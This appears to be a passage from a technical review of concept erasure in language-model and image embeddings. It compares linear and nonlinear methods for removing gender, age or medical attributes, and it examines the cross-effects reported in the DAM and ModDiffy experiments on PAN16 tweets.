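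A useful representation has to distinguish inputs by their features. Suppose a network recognises surgeons mainly by whether their biographies mention operations. Only some surgeons' biographies do, so the representation reveals something about a surgeon's biography that the job title doesn't. Only an exact copy of the label would avoid this, and a network given only the text usually can't produce one.

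The theorem rules out a representation that hides all attributes at once, including those that nobody thought to list. A representation could still hide both gender and age, because the attribute that leaks may be harmless.

### Removing an attribute within each task label

The study of celebrity faces and chest X-rays by He and colleagues uses the same standard, leakage beyond the task label. People who receive the X-ray embeddings should be able to detect collapsed lungs without learning which patients had a chest tube, because a chest tube indicates past invasive treatment.

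Doctors use chest tubes to treat collapsed lungs, so one can often infer from the diagnosis alone whether a patient had a tube. He and colleagues call this kind of inference imputation. If β is the difference in the rate of collapsed lungs between patients with and without a tube, ranking patients by diagnosis alone detects tubes with an AUROC of 0.5 + |β|/2. In their data β is about 0.77, which gives an AUROC of 0.886. Conditional leakage is whatever the embeddings reveal about tubes among patients with the same diagnosis.

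A linear eraser such as LEACE can't eliminate conditional leakage if the attribute is related to the task and the task remains linearly predictable. The proof uses the same decomposition that separated correlated labels from other causes of cross-effects, with diagnosis in place of age. LEACE makes the total covariance between the vectors and the tube label zero, so the erased vectors satisfy

0 = (1 − q) c₀ + q c₁ + q(1 − q)(p₁ − p₀)(μ₁ − μ₀)

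The symbols are the same as there, with subscript 1 for patients with a collapsed lung and 0 for the others, so c₁ and c₀ are now the covariances between the vector and the tube label within each diagnosis group. If tubes are more common with one diagnosis, p₁ and p₀ differ, and if a linear classifier can still detect the diagnosis, μ₁ and μ₀ differ. When both pairs differ, the last term is not zero, so c₀ and c₁ can't both be zero, and a linear probe can detect tubes within at least one diagnosis group.

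This also applies to erasers designed to preserve the task, such as SPLINCE, which removes the vector's covariance with the attribute but keeps its covariance with the task label. SPLINCE deletes the same direction as LEACE for a binary attribute, and a linear classifier retrained after either eraser makes the same predictions unless training penalizes its weights. On the X-rays, the two erasers' results for retrained linear classifiers and probes differed by at most 0.009.

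#### Predicting the loss

A linear task classifier performs worse after LEACE because of the same shift that made old men harder to tell from young women. If 80% of the men and 20% of the women are surgeons (β = 0.6), LEACE makes male surgeons harder to tell from women who are not surgeons.

He and colleagues derive how much harder it becomes to distinguish male surgeons from women who are not surgeons, assuming normally distributed scores with equal variances. If z is the normal quantile of the AUROC within each gender, the AUROC for this comparison is Φ((1 − β)z), where Φ is the normal distribution function. An AUROC of 0.90 corresponds to z = 1.28, so it drops to Φ(0.51) = 0.70. Between female surgeons and men who are not surgeons, it rises to Φ(2.05) = 0.98. With equally many men and women, the comparison whose AUROC falls makes up 64% of all pairs, and the one whose AUROC rises makes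 up only 4%. If every comparison started at 0.90, the overall AUROC would end at 0.77.

This formula needs only measurements from before the erasure. Across the 85 face pairs, it predicted the loss from comparisons between groups with an average error of about 0.003 and explained 92% to 96% of the variation. On the X-rays, it predicted a loss of 0.146, but the measured loss was 0.128. It overestimated this loss because the derivation assumes that the groups' average scores are exactly equal, and on new patients they are only roughly equal. The formula greatly overestimates the loss for nonlinear classifiers.

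#### The task-conditional eraser

Task-conditional LEACE deletes only the directions of c₀ and c₁. This makes the average vector the same for patients with and without a tube within each diagnosis, at least in the data used for fitting. The method requires diagnosis and tube labels for every patient during fitting, but not when it is applied.

He and colleagues tested it on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. Of these, 3,196 showed a collapsed lung and 1,423 showed a chest tube; 1,253 showed both. Their main encoder was RAD-DINO, a network trained on chest X-rays from other sources. They fitted the erasers on one group of patients, trained the tube probes on another and evaluated everything on a third. To measure conditional leakage, they also gave the probes the true diagnosis and scored only comparisons between patients who shared it.

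| AUROC on the X-rays | No removal | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Diagnosis, nonlinear classifier | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube, same diagnosis, better probe | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, same diagnosis, linear probe | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Tube, all patients, better probe | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |

LEACE lowered the linear classifier's AUROC by 0.176, while the task-conditional version lowered it by only 0.042 and left about the same conditional leakage. The nonlinear classifier lost little performance with either eraser, as did nonlinear probes on the faces after LEACE.

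A detector can use a visible tube as a sign of a collapsed lung, and the task-conditional eraser keeps part of that shortcut. The shortcut does not fully explain the eraser's advantage over LEACE, because the eraser also gave better results on images without any tube, with an AUROC of 0.854 compared with 0.808.

The last row of the table shows that an ordinary leakage test can be misleading. After LEACE, the probe scored 0.804 across all patients, below the 0.886 achievable from the diagnosis alone. A hospital that compared only these numbers would conclude that its embeddings revealed nothing beyond the diagnosis, but they still carry information about which patients with the same diagnosis have tubes. Task-conditional LEACE would also appear to leak more than LEACE, because the test includes inferences that the diagnosis permits anyway.

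Some of the remaining linear leakage comes from applying an eraser to patients it wasn't fitted on. To separate this from the leakage that the proof predicts, He and colleagues refitted both erasers on the same embeddings that they released. After LEACE, linear probes still scored 0.564 among patients without a collapsed lung and 0.530 among those with one. After task-conditional LEACE, the probes scored 0.502 and 0.483, which is about chance.

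#### How far the results generalise

On the faces, LEACE left 91.5% to 97.3% of the conditional leakage, depending on the encoder. Probes given the task label still detected the erased attribute with an average AUROC of 0.860 to 0.900. With task-conditional LEACE, the AUROC was 0.004 to 0.009 lower.

The test of whether it also reduces the harm to the task over all 85 pairs narrowly missed significance. The loss from comparisons between groups fell from 0.011–0.014 to 0.0044–0.0069, but correcting for twelve tests raised the p-values for the four encoders from 0.014–0.039 to 0.056–0.109. Most of the pairs are only weakly associated, so there was little avoidable loss to reduce. The mean |β| was 0.013 in the lowest third of pairs and 0.226 in the highest, compared with 0.77 on the X-rays.

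The evidence for a large benefit therefore comes from a single medical pair. Exploratory analyses had already used the X-ray data. Few patients had a tube without a collapsed lung, so the eraser had to estimate one of its directions, in 768 dimensions, from about 100 such images. With two other encoders, task-conditional LEACE again avoided about three quarters of the linear loss, but conditional leakage was 0.025 and 0.023 higher than after LEACE. These increases are within the planned margin of 0.079, which reflects measurement noise and is wide enough to hide a modest disadvantage.

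### From one attribute to gender and age together

Every experiment in that study pairs a task label with one attribute to remove, and none of the 85 pairs of face labels combines male and young. But the proof applies to each attribute separately, so if a developer uses a linear eraser to remove gender and age from the whole population, and both are related to a task that remains linearly predictable, each will leak within at least one task label.

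The same reasoning extends the cost formula to two attributes. In dataset A, with base rates of 70%, 50%, 50% and 30%, removing gender shifts men's scores down relative to women's by 0.2 times the distance between surgeons and others. Removing age shifts old people's scores down by the same amount relative to young people's. Between old men and young women, the two shifts add up to 0.4 times that distance. If the AUROC between old male surgeons and young women who are not surgeons starts at 0.90, removing gender lowers it to 0.85, and removing both attributes lowers it to 0.78. These figures are calculated under the formula's assumptions, and nobody has tested them on real embeddings.

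A task-conditional eraser for both attributes is also easy to specify. Within each task label, gender takes up at most one direction and five age groups take up at most four, so a task with two labels requires deleting up to 10 directions. With 28 occupations, the limit is 140, or 18% of a BERT-Base vector, and removing that many could itself start to do damage. The developer would also need enough men, women and people of every age group in each occupation. The rarity of chest-tube patients caused the same problem on a smaller scale.

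### The price of stopping nonlinear probes

Linear erasure reduces task accuracy only slightly, partly because it leaves much of the information that nonlinear probes can recover. In the biography experiment in *LEACE*, erasing gender lowered accuracy at predicting professions by two points. Methods that also defend against nonlinear probes have usually lowered accuracy much more on the same kind of data. The standard benchmark, Bias in Bios, contains about 400,000 web biographies covering 28 occupations. Before removal, classifiers on BERT's vectors predict occupation with 80.0% accuracy and gender with 99.4%, compared with about 54% for always guessing "male".

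LEOPARD, the method from *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, looks for a projection that gives the vectors of men and women the same distribution. It removes more when the projection keeps fewer dimensions. It measures the difference between the distributions with a kernel, which in effect compares the averages of a very large number of nonlinear features. The better version applies a linear eraser first, because the basic version has trouble removing strong linear signals.

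| Dimensions kept by LEOPARD | Gender probe | Occupation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 768 (no removal) | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| 150 | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| 50 | 54.1% | 54.1% |

The last step, from 150 dimensions to 50, lowers the gender score by less than two points but occupation accuracy by more than eleven. A developer who can tolerate slight leakage should therefore stop earlier.

To limit the damage to the task, Akbari and colleagues train each of Obliviator's encoders to keep its output dependent on the original vectors and, in the supervised version, on the occupation label. After each encoder, the method selects features that align well with this information but have no covariance with gender. This makes the information easier for the next encoder to preserve.

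*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* uses a conditional autoencoder. An encoder transforms the BERT vector, and a decoder is trained to reconstruct the original from the encoder's output and the person's gender label. Since the decoder already gets the gender, the encoder can drop it without making the reconstruction worse, and a penalty on statistical dependence between the encoder's output and gender pushes it to do so. The method uses no occupation labels. If the reconstruction is perfect and the encoder's output is independent of gender, that output provably keeps as much information about the input as any gender-independent representation can. The proof assumes that everything else in the text is independent of gender, which is not true of real biographies.

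The same paper compares the autoencoder with Obliviator on four language models. All figures are approximate readings of accuracy at similar gender leakage:

| Language model | Gender probe | Obliviator, occupation | Autoencoder, occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 56% (61% supervised) | 74% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 56–65% | 70% |
| DeepSeek | 57% | 50–70% | 76% |
| LLaMA | 63% | 66–74% | 81% |

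On BERT, the autoencoder thus loses about 6 points, while Obliviator loses about 19 to 24. LEOPARD's numbers from the other table should not be added to this ranking because the probes differ. A probe too weak to find the remaining information can make removal seem complete at a smaller loss in task performance. Akbari and colleagues trained a single deep encoder to remove gender and found that neural-network probes performed at chance on the result, while a support vector machine, another nonlinear classifier, still reached about 80%.

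#### How much of this loss is necessary

For a task with many labels, the base-rate bound uses half the sum of the differences in label shares. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* reports that, on the unedited BERT vectors, a classifier's predicted occupation shares differ between men and women by a total of 0.57. If the true occupations differ by about as much, the error rates for men and women must add up to at least 28 points, and accuracy can't exceed about 87%. All of the methods and the original classifier have accuracies far below that. The large differences between methods at similar leakage also suggest that much of the older methods' loss was avoidable.

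Akbari and colleagues got better results with more capable language models, which supports the same conclusion. Using DeepSeek's representations, and with occupation labels available during removal, they could remove gender completely while reducing occupation accuracy only slightly.

Their experiment on tweets isolates the effect of correlated labels. The task was to tell happy tweets from sad ones, and the attribute was whether the author wrote in African-American or Standard American English, which the dataset uses as a proxy for race. They varied the share of African-American English among happy tweets and used the complementary share among sad tweets. The last column gives the limit from base rates under complete removal, assuming equal numbers of happy and sad tweets and the same imbalance in the test data.

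| Share among happy tweets | Accuracy before removal | Race probe at 65% | Race probe at 55% | Base-rate limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4% | 74.8% | 74.5% | 100% |
| 60% | 75.6% | 72.9% | 69.6% | 90% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 68.8% | 62.8% | 80% |
| 80% | 72.4% | 64.1% | 57.8% | 70% |

Removal lowered accuracy by less than one point without a correlation and by almost 15 points with an 80% share. The loss clearly depends on the association between task and attribute, but accuracy was also well below the limit in every row. At 60%, for example, the base rates are the same as in the first surgeon example and would permit 90% accuracy. The eraser did not use sentiment labels here, and it may have removed some sentiment information because that information helped to predict race in the skewed sample.

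*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* uses a simulation to test how a selective nonlinear eraser affects other attributes when labels are correlated. Each artificial input contained three hidden numbers and a four-class attribute related to only one of them. The eraser, an autoencoder, kept leakage of the attribute at chance (25%) however strong the relation was. Both unrelated numbers remained almost perfectly recoverable. The related number became gradually harder to recover as the relation strengthened, but most of it survived up to a correlation of 0.5 with the score that determined the attribute. If the removed attribute is gender and the related number is age, the loss of age information is the cross-effect that correlated labels should produce, and there is little sign that the method caused additional damage.

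### Separating the task from the attribute before removal

If much of the cost comes from features that the task and the attribute share, it may help to separate the two before erasing anything. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, tested this idea. They first measure how well a linear probe can predict each concept, compared with a constant guess. They then erase one concept with LEACE and calculate what share of the other's score disappears:

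interference = 1 − (score after erasure) / (score before erasure)

This directly measures a cross-effect, or how much removal harms the task if the other concept is the task label. Pont and Garth average this measure over both directions and train a transformation of the vectors that lowers the interference between task and attribute while preserving the task. An existing eraser then removes the attribute from the transformed vectors.

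They combined this preparation with seven erasers on four datasets and measured accuracy in the worst group, where each group is a combination of task label and attribute. Linear leakage had to be below 10% after adjustment for chance. The preparation improved every eraser on every dataset, by 21.9 points on average. On a subset of the biographies, worst-group accuracy was 59.5% with the best eraser alone and 83.5% with the best combination. It was 78.8% before removal, presumably because the original classifier relied on gender and made more mistakes about people in occupations that are unusual for their gender. The gains were much smaller on tweets and online comments, where the best results rose by about 5 to 6 points.

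Such high accuracy in the worst group raises the question of how complete the removal was. Suppose the base rates are π₁ for men and π₀ for women, with π₁ the larger, and a classifier has an accuracy of at least w in all four groups. It then labels at least wπ₁ of the men as positive, and at most π₀ + (1 − w)(1 − π₀) of the women. If the representation hides gender completely, these shares must be able to coincide, which requires

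w ≤ 1 / (1 + π₁ − π₀)

If the base rates in this dataset differ by more than about 20 points, an accuracy of 83.5% therefore means that the vectors still contain some information about gender. The main comparison measured leakage only with linear probes, so it can't rule out information that nonlinear probes would find.

None of these nonlinear studies tested removing two attributes from the same representation. LEOPARD suggests adding up one loss per attribute, which would match the distributions for gender and for age but not necessarily for their combinations. The autoencoder's decoder could receive both labels, and its penalty could apply to all ten gender-age combinations. Pont and Garth define interference for every pair of concepts in a collection, so their method could try to separate gender, age and the task from one another at once. The published task-performance curves don't show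 whether removing the second attribute would harm the task as much as removing the first, or less because the first removal had already deleted part of the second attribute.

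## How gender and age overlap in written language

If men and older people tend to use the same words, a network trained on text may learn features that mix gender and age, and removing one attribute could then damage the other. Studies of blogs and tweets can test whether the two attributes share linguistic markers, without looking inside a network.

### Shared markers in blogs

The most direct comparison comes from *Mining the Blogosphere*, by Argamon, Koppel and colleagues (2007). In August 2004 they collected the blogs of everyone on one site who gave their gender and age and had written at least 500 words. Over 60% of the bloggers aged 17 or under were female, while over 60% of the older ones were male. Because gender and age were correlated in this population, a network could have learned to use one to predict the other even if no word marked both.

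To prevent this, the researchers randomly deleted blogs until every age group had as many men as women. *The Blog Authorship Corpus*, the public release of the data, describes the same balance. That left 19,320 blogs with over 140 million words. People aged 13 to 17 wrote 8,240 of them, people aged 23 to 27 wrote 8,086, and people aged 33 to 47 wrote 2,994. The researchers left gaps between the age groups because a blog can span several years of its author's life.

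Argamon and colleagues then took the 1,000 most common words. They sorted the 323 function words, such as articles and pronouns, by part of speech. For the other 677 they used factor analysis, which groups words that tend to occur in the same blogs, and obtained 20 groups, most of them recognisable topics. Seventeen of the topics and parts of speech varied significantly with age:

| Word group | More common among | More common among |
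|---|---|---|
| Articles, prepositions | Men | Older writers |
| Religion, politics, business, internet | Men | Older writers |
| Personal pronouns, conjunctions, auxiliary verbs | Women | Younger writers |
| Conversation, home life, fun, romance, swearing | Women | Younger writers |
| Family | Women | Older writers |
| Music | Men | Younger writers |
| School | No significant difference | Younger writers |

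Fourteen of the 17 follow the same pattern, in which the markers of men are also the markers of older writers. The pattern includes grammar as well as subject matter, so teenagers writing about teenage topics can't fully explain it. Using function words alone, the classifier placed 69.4% of the blogs in the correct age group out of three, compared with 77.4% when it also used the most informative words.

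The agreement is even closer for individual words. The researchers looked at 316 words that were among both the 1,000 most informative about gender and the 1,000 most informative about age. For each word, they compared the ratio of men's use to women's with the ratio of the oldest group's use to the teenagers'. With one exception, the words that men used more were also used more by the oldest group, and the words that women used more were also used more by the teenagers. The exception was "husband", which older women presumably used most. The logarithms of the two ratios had a correlation of 0.71, so one accounts for about half of the variation in the other.

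This probably overstates the overlap in the vocabulary as a whole. The researchers chose the 316 words using a sample they set aside before balancing the data. Most teenagers in such a sample would be girls, so a word typical of women would also look somewhat typical of teenagers, and the selection would favour words on which the two attributes agree. The word groups in the table don't have this problem, because they come from the most common words in the balanced corpus.

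The blog figure of 0.71 describes a selected list of words and counts each word separately, while the angle between gender and age in the earlier formula describes a network's whole representation after whitening. The figure therefore also can't be used as the cosine of that angle to conclude that removing gender would leave about 70% of the age signal.

Argamon and colleagues suggest that both differences come from a single factor, which is whether a person writes more about their inner life or about the outside world. A network that captured only this factor would put older men at one end of a scale, teenage girls at the other, and older women and teenage boys in the middle. This is the earlier example of a coordinate equal to gender plus age, where removing gender also destroys the information about age.

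The exceptions can separate the two attributes. Family words are most typical of older women and least typical of young men, so a feature based on them is roughly age minus gender. Adding it to the first feature cancels gender and leaves age. A network that encodes both features well could therefore lose gender and keep age, even though most words in its input mark both. If it encodes the family feature only weakly, noise in that feature will limit how much age information survives.

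The study covers only people writing in 2004, so it can't separate the effect of getting older from differences between generations. The overlap between gender and age would be the same in either case for an eraser fitted to those blogs. But if the differences were generational, the words that mark age today could be quite different.

### Guessing gender and age from tweets

The evidence from Twitter is weaker. *Why Gender and Age Prediction from Tweets is Hard* (Nguyen, Trieschnigg and colleagues, 2014) describes an online game in which players guessed the gender and age of 200 Dutch Twitter users. Players saw 20 to 40 tweets by each user and made 41,989 valid guesses, about 210 per user. The majority guessed the gender of 84% of the users correctly. The average age guess was off by 4.8 years, and it was consistently too low for users in their late twenties and older.

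One explanation the researchers offer for the age errors is that people between about 30 and 55 write in the most standard way because of pressure to conform at work. Earlier work by members of the same team also found that language differs less between older age groups than between younger ones. If the overlap between gender and age comes mainly from the contrast between teenagers and adults, it may therefore matter less in data about adults only.

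One user was a 16-year-old boy whose tweets contained hearts and phrases like "loveyou". Of the 181 players who saw them, 77% thought the writer was female. Nguyen and colleagues point out that he mostly talked to female friends and may have adapted his style to theirs. The case also fits the pattern found in blogs, where the signs of being young and of being female are largely the same.

If that pattern held for these tweets, women's gender should become harder to guess as they get older, and men's should become easier. The first prediction has some support, since guesses were more divided for older women, with a correlation of 0.27 between age and disagreement, but only 17 of the women were 40 or older. The researchers themselves suggest that older women emphasise other aspects of their identity. They report no corresponding trend for men.

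A gender classifier trained on the words of other Dutch users did not support the idea that gender and age share markers. Its scores had no significant relation to age, although a correlation of about 0.14 would have been significant with 200 users. If a high score means "probably male", shared markers should have given older users higher scores. However, Nguyen and colleagues describe the score as the classifier's confidence, and opposite trends in confidence for men and women could cancel out. The players' guesses are limited in a different way because they measure readers' expectations of men, women and age groups, which can be wrong.

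### Who wrote the PAN16 tweets

Hauzenberger, Masoudian and their colleagues tested the removal of gender and age on PAN16, so the dataset's composition affects how to interpret their results. PAN16 comes from a competition in guessing authors' characteristics, described in *Overview of the 4th Author Profiling Task at PAN 2016* (Rangel, Rosso and colleagues, 2016). The English training data contains up to 1,000 tweets from each of 428 people.

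The organisers had compiled most of this material for their 2014 competition. They looked for public LinkedIn profiles that linked to a personal Twitter account. If a profile gave no date of birth, they estimated the person's age from the year they started a degree. Someone who started between 1997 and 2006, for example, went into the group aged 25 to 34. People who went to university late could therefore end up in a group that was too young. The organisers inferred gender from the name and photograph. Two annotators labelled each person, a third settled disagreements, and the team discarded unclear cases.

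The table compares the authors with the sample of about 200,000 tweets that Kumar, Lesota and colleagues (2023), in *Parameter-efficient Modularised Bias Mitigation via AdapterFusion*, drew from this data for removal experiments:

| Age group | Authors | Share of authors | Share of sampled tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 26 | 6% | 7% |
| 25–34 | 136 | 32% | 34% |
| 35–49 | 182 | 43% | 40% |
| 50–64 | 78 | 18% | 18% |
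| 65+ | 6 | 1% | 1% |

These people differ considerably from the bloggers of 2004. None are teenagers, and many people in a sample found through LinkedIn will tweet about their work. Still, some markers seem to carry over between tweets and blogs. When the competitors trained their systems on the tweets and applied them to blogs by 78 other people, the best results were 75.6% for gender and 59.0% for the five age groups. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because they are the best of about twenty systems on a small test set.

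#### Is gender balanced within each age group?

Half of the 428 authors are men and half are women. This doesn't make gender independent of age, since the men could still be older than the women. Some of the profiles came from lists of influential users in fields such as banking and energy. In the *Overview of the 2nd Author Profiling Task at PAN 2014* (Rangel, Rosso and colleagues, 2014), the organisers describe these profiles as hard to balance by age and gender, because influential users in those fields tended to be men aged 35 to 49.

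The overviews do not give the number of men and women in each age group of the Twitter data, but the totals suggest that the organisers made them equal. Every age group has an even number of authors, in English and Spanish and in all three parts of the 2016 collection. Agrawal and Gonçalves (2016), in *Age and Gender Identification using Stacking for Classification*, list a slightly larger version of the English data, with 218 men and 218 women. The five age groups in the 428-author version are smaller than theirs by 2, 4, 0, 2 and 0 people. If users had dropped out one by one as they deleted their accounts, some of these differences would probably be odd. Even differences are what one would expect if the organisers removed people in pairs to keep each age group balanced.

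If so, gender and age are independent across authors, and a correlation between the labels at the author level can't explain why removing one attribute affects the other.

#### How correlation can return among the tweets

Networks train on tweets, however, and some authors contribute many more tweets than others. *GronUP* (Busger op Vollenbroek, Carlotto and colleagues, 2016) reports an average of 658 tweets per English-language author. If the youngest group consisted of 13 men with an average of 800 tweets and 13 women with an average of 500, men would have written 62% of the group's tweets. If the imbalance went the other way among older authors, gender and age would be correlated among the tweets.

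Kumar and colleagues sampled their tweets so that half mentioned another user, and 54% of the sample came from men. They give figures for gender and age separately but not for the combinations, so the correlation between the two in the sample is unknown.

A rough calculation suggests that only a large imbalance would matter much. Suppose men wrote 60% of the tweets by people aged 35 or over. To reach 54% overall, they would need to have written about 45% of the tweets by younger people. Then 65.6% of men's tweets and 51.3% of women's tweets would come from the older groups, a difference of 14 points. In the most strongly associated face pairs that He and colleagues tested, the average difference was 22.6 points, and the correlation lowered a linear probe's AUROC by less than 0.04. That result applies to linear erasure, and adversarial removal may respond differently to the same correlation.

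Kumar et al. and Hauzenberger et al. both suggest that gender and age are correlated in this dataset. They infer this from the cross-effects in their own removal experiments, but shared features or unselective removal could also explain those effects.

#### Recognising the author

The small number of people in the sample could also link gender and age. Kumar and colleagues randomly split 200,000 tweets from about 430 people into training, validation and test data, so nearly everyone has tweets in both the training and test data. A probe could then learn to identify individual people, for example by their employer or a favourite hashtag, and use this to predict both their gender and their age.

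A feature that identifies a person reveals both their gender and their age, even if the two attributes share no markers in the language generally and are perfectly balanced among the authors. An encoder that discards such features to hide gender would make age harder to predict too. Age scores are especially sensitive to this effect because one fifth of the balanced accuracy for age depends on tweets by the six people aged 65 or over. Testing probes only on people whose tweets were absent from the training data would show how much of the leakage depends on recognising authors.

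### From shared words to shared features

Even when the words that indicate gender and age overlap strongly, a network may store the two attributes in different places. It can use the same word for several features, and it also uses context. "My husband" and "her husband" share a noun but suggest different things about the writer. Training for a task can also weaken features the task doesn't need, so two networks that process the same tweets may differ in how much they mix the attributes.

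Hauzenberger and colleagues provide limited evidence about this overlap inside the network. For each attribute, they trained a module, a sparse set of changes to BERT-Base's weights that removes the attribute when added to the model. They limited each module to 1% of the weights. On PAN16, the age module changed the full 1%, or about 1.1 million weights, while the gender module changed only 0.01%, or about 11,000. Even if the age module also changed all of those 11,000, the gender module would leave about 99% of the age module's weights unchanged.

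The differences between the gender and age modules are weak evidence that the network stores the two attributes separately. Different weights can affect the same direction of the final vector, so a small gender module could still alter information about age. The age module may also be larger because it has to hide five classes instead of two. The researchers conclude that gender removal happens mostly in the lower layers and age removal in the higher ones, but the evidence comes mainly from biographies. On the tweets, both modules changed the largest share of weights in the top layer, 0.04% for gender and 7% for age.

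## Experiments that remove gender, age or both from tweets

Two studies from Johannes Kepler University Linz removed gender, age or both from networks trained on the PAN16 tweets. Kumar and colleagues developed DAM (Debiasing with Adapter Modules), and Hauzenberger and colleagues developed ModDiffy (Modular Debiasing with Diff Subnetworks). Each method removes an attribute with a module that users can switch on or off, and both papers also test ordinary adversarial removal. Removing one attribute usually made the other harder to predict too, often much harder. Both teams take this as a sign that gender and age are correlated in the data, but their results fit that explanation poorly.

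The task comes from Elazar and Goldberg, who collected tweets that mention another user, deleted the usernames, and trained a network to tell these tweets from others. This roughly separates conversation from other tweets. Their small network reached 77.5% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. BERT-Base exceeded 92% in the Linz studies, which also used BERT-Mini, a model with about a tenth as many weights. Both studies report the best of five probes, averaged over three training runs for DAM and five for ModDiffy.

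### DAM: one adapter per attribute

BERT processes a text in a series of blocks, each of which revises the vectors from the previous block. An adapter is a small network with one hidden layer that developers add to a block to change what the model does without changing BERT's own weights.

DAM trains in three stages. The first produces a task adapter, which learns to predict mentions. The second produces a removal adapter for each attribute, using the reversed gradient from that attribute's adversary. This stage ignores the task, so nothing rewards a removal adapter for keeping any information. In the third stage, the researchers freeze all the adapters and train a fusion layer to combine them. If the task, gender and age adapters produce the vectors v₀, v₁ and v₂, the fusion layer computes

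a₀v₀ + a₁v₁ + a₂v₂

The weights a₀, a₁ and a₂ add up to 1, and an attention mechanism recalculates them for each input. The fusion layer trains on the task and against both adversaries at once. A user can get the original model back by using only the task adapter's output. Removal is therefore either on or off, though later methods from the same group make its strength adjustable.

These are the results on BERT-Base:

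| DAM | Task accuracy | Gender probe | Age probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 92.3% | 70.0% | 42.9% |
| Gender only | 92.3% | 52.8% | 28.1% |
| Age only | 92.1% | 59.2% | 21.2% |
| Both | 92.4% | 51.6% | 22.0% |

Removal hardly affected task performance, and removing both attributes together reduced the leakage of each about as much as removing that attribute alone. The cross-effects were large. Removing only gender lowered the age probe's score from 22.9 to 8.1 points above chance, a 65% reduction, although no adversary targeted age. Removing only age reduced gender leakage by 54%. Kumar and colleagues call both effects "slight", which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

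On BERT-Mini, the corresponding shares were 62% for age and 37% for gender. The age share is uncertain because the original model's age score had a standard deviation of 6.8 points across just three runs.

Kumar and colleagues also looked at the fusion weights for a sample of tweets. The task adapter received a weight close to 1, and the removal adapters only slightly above 0. The fusion layer also trains against the adversaries, so it may remove much of the gender and age information. DAM's good results for both attributes therefore don't show that one can train two removals separately and simply combine them.

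### ModDiffy: a sparse set of weight changes per attribute

ModDiffy changes BERT's weights directly. If θ is the list of the trained network's weights, the gender module δ₁ is a list of the same length that is almost all zeros, and δ₂ is a similar list for age. Running the network with θ + δ₁ removes gender, running it with θ + δ₂ removes age, and running it with θ + δ₁ + δ₂ is meant to remove both.

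To train a module, the researchers give every weight two new parameters, one for the size of the change and one that determines whether the change applies. The module's loss combines task performance, the reversed adversarial loss and a penalty on the number of changes. The researchers then keep only the largest changes and continue training those. All versions of the network use the same task classifier, which is supposed to keep their vectors compatible so that users can add modules together.

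Hauzenberger and colleagues trained the modules in two ways. In post-hoc training, they trained the network and its task classifier, froze both, and then trained the modules. In parallel training, they used each batch of tweets to update the network on the task and then to update each module in turn. Post-hoc training is more practical because it works on a finished model, but parallel training generally removed more information about gender and age.

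For comparison, the same paper applies adversarial removal while fine-tuning all of BERT-Base's weights, without modules:

| Full fine-tuning | Task accuracy | Gender probe | Age probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 93.5% | 70.4% | 53.6% |
| Gender only | 93.7% | 52.3% | 34.8% |
| Age only | 92.9% | 52.3% | 31.4% |
| Both | 93.0% | 51.7% | 33.9% |

Removing gender eliminated 56% of the above-chance age leakage. Removing age eliminated 89% of the gender leakage, exactly as much as removing gender did.

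#### Scores from the two papers are not comparable

DAM's lower age scores don't show that it hides age better, because the two papers' leakage figures also differ without any removal. After ordinary fine-tuning, the age probe scores 42.3% on BERT-Base in the DAM paper and 53.6% in the ModDiffy paper. On BERT-Mini, it scores 30.8% and 46.8%, respectively.

Differences in how the probes were trained may explain part of this. Hauzenberger and colleagues trained theirs for up to 40 passes at a learning rate of 0.0001. Kumar and colleagues list 20 passes and a rate of 0.00002 as their general settings, and probes trained with those settings would have learned less.

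Converting the scores into shares doesn't solve the problem. Fully fine-tuning BERT-Mini to remove gender also removed 49% of the age leakage in the DAM paper and 17% in the ModDiffy paper, although both used the same data source and type of removal.

### Removing both attributes

Removing both attributes together does not always work as well as removing one alone. In the DAM paper, the gender probe scored 59.1% after full fine-tuning of BERT-Mini against both adversaries, compared with 54.6% when only gender was targeted and 57.3% when only age was. The age probe scored 24.9% after joint removal and 22.3% after removing only age. For both attributes, joint removal left about twice as much above-chance leakage as targeting that attribute alone. In the ModDiffy paper, joint fine-tuning of BERT-Mini also hid gender less well than targeting gender alone (57.0% compared with 54.6%), but age leakage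 was slightly lower.

In the DAM paper, fine-tuning BERT-Base to remove gender and age together hid gender well (the gender probe scored 52.0%), but the age probe scored 27.4%, compared with 21.9% when only age was the target. The 27.4% is an average over three runs with a standard deviation of 5.4 points, so one bad run could account for much of the difference.

Kumar and colleagues attribute the problem to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses one ability while learning another. Both adversaries train at the same time, so a conflict between their gradients seems a more natural description. Kumar and colleagues also state that joint fine-tuning failed to remove age, but on BERT-Base it removed two thirds of the above-chance leakage.

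Joint removal worked best in ModDiffy's parallel version. On BERT-Base, it lowered the probe scores to 52.3% for gender and 28.3% for age, with task accuracy at 93.8%. Both probe scores were lower than with either module alone. Part of this advantage may come from stronger removal, since adding a second adversary with the same weight doubles the total adversarial weight. A fair comparison would include removing a single attribute at twice the weight.

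#### Adding two separately trained modules

ModDiffy allows a direct test of whether separate removals combine. In this table, each cell gives the gender score followed by the age score:

| ModDiffy | Gender module | Age module | Both modules added | One module trained for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc, BERT-Base | 57.0 / 45.4 | 63.7 / 31.7 | 57.7 / 32.0 | 52.6 / 30.9 |
| Parallel, BERT-Base | 53.0 / 32.2 | 53.8 / 30.1 | 52.8 / 30.2 | 52.3 / 28.3 |
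| Post-hoc, BERT-Mini | 55.7 / 42.7 | 62.3 / 34.8 | 59.3 / 37.3 | 56.7 / 35.1 |
| Parallel, BERT-Mini | 55.9 / 41.7 | 61.3 / 37.6 | 60.7 / 39.6 | 55.5 / 33.7 |

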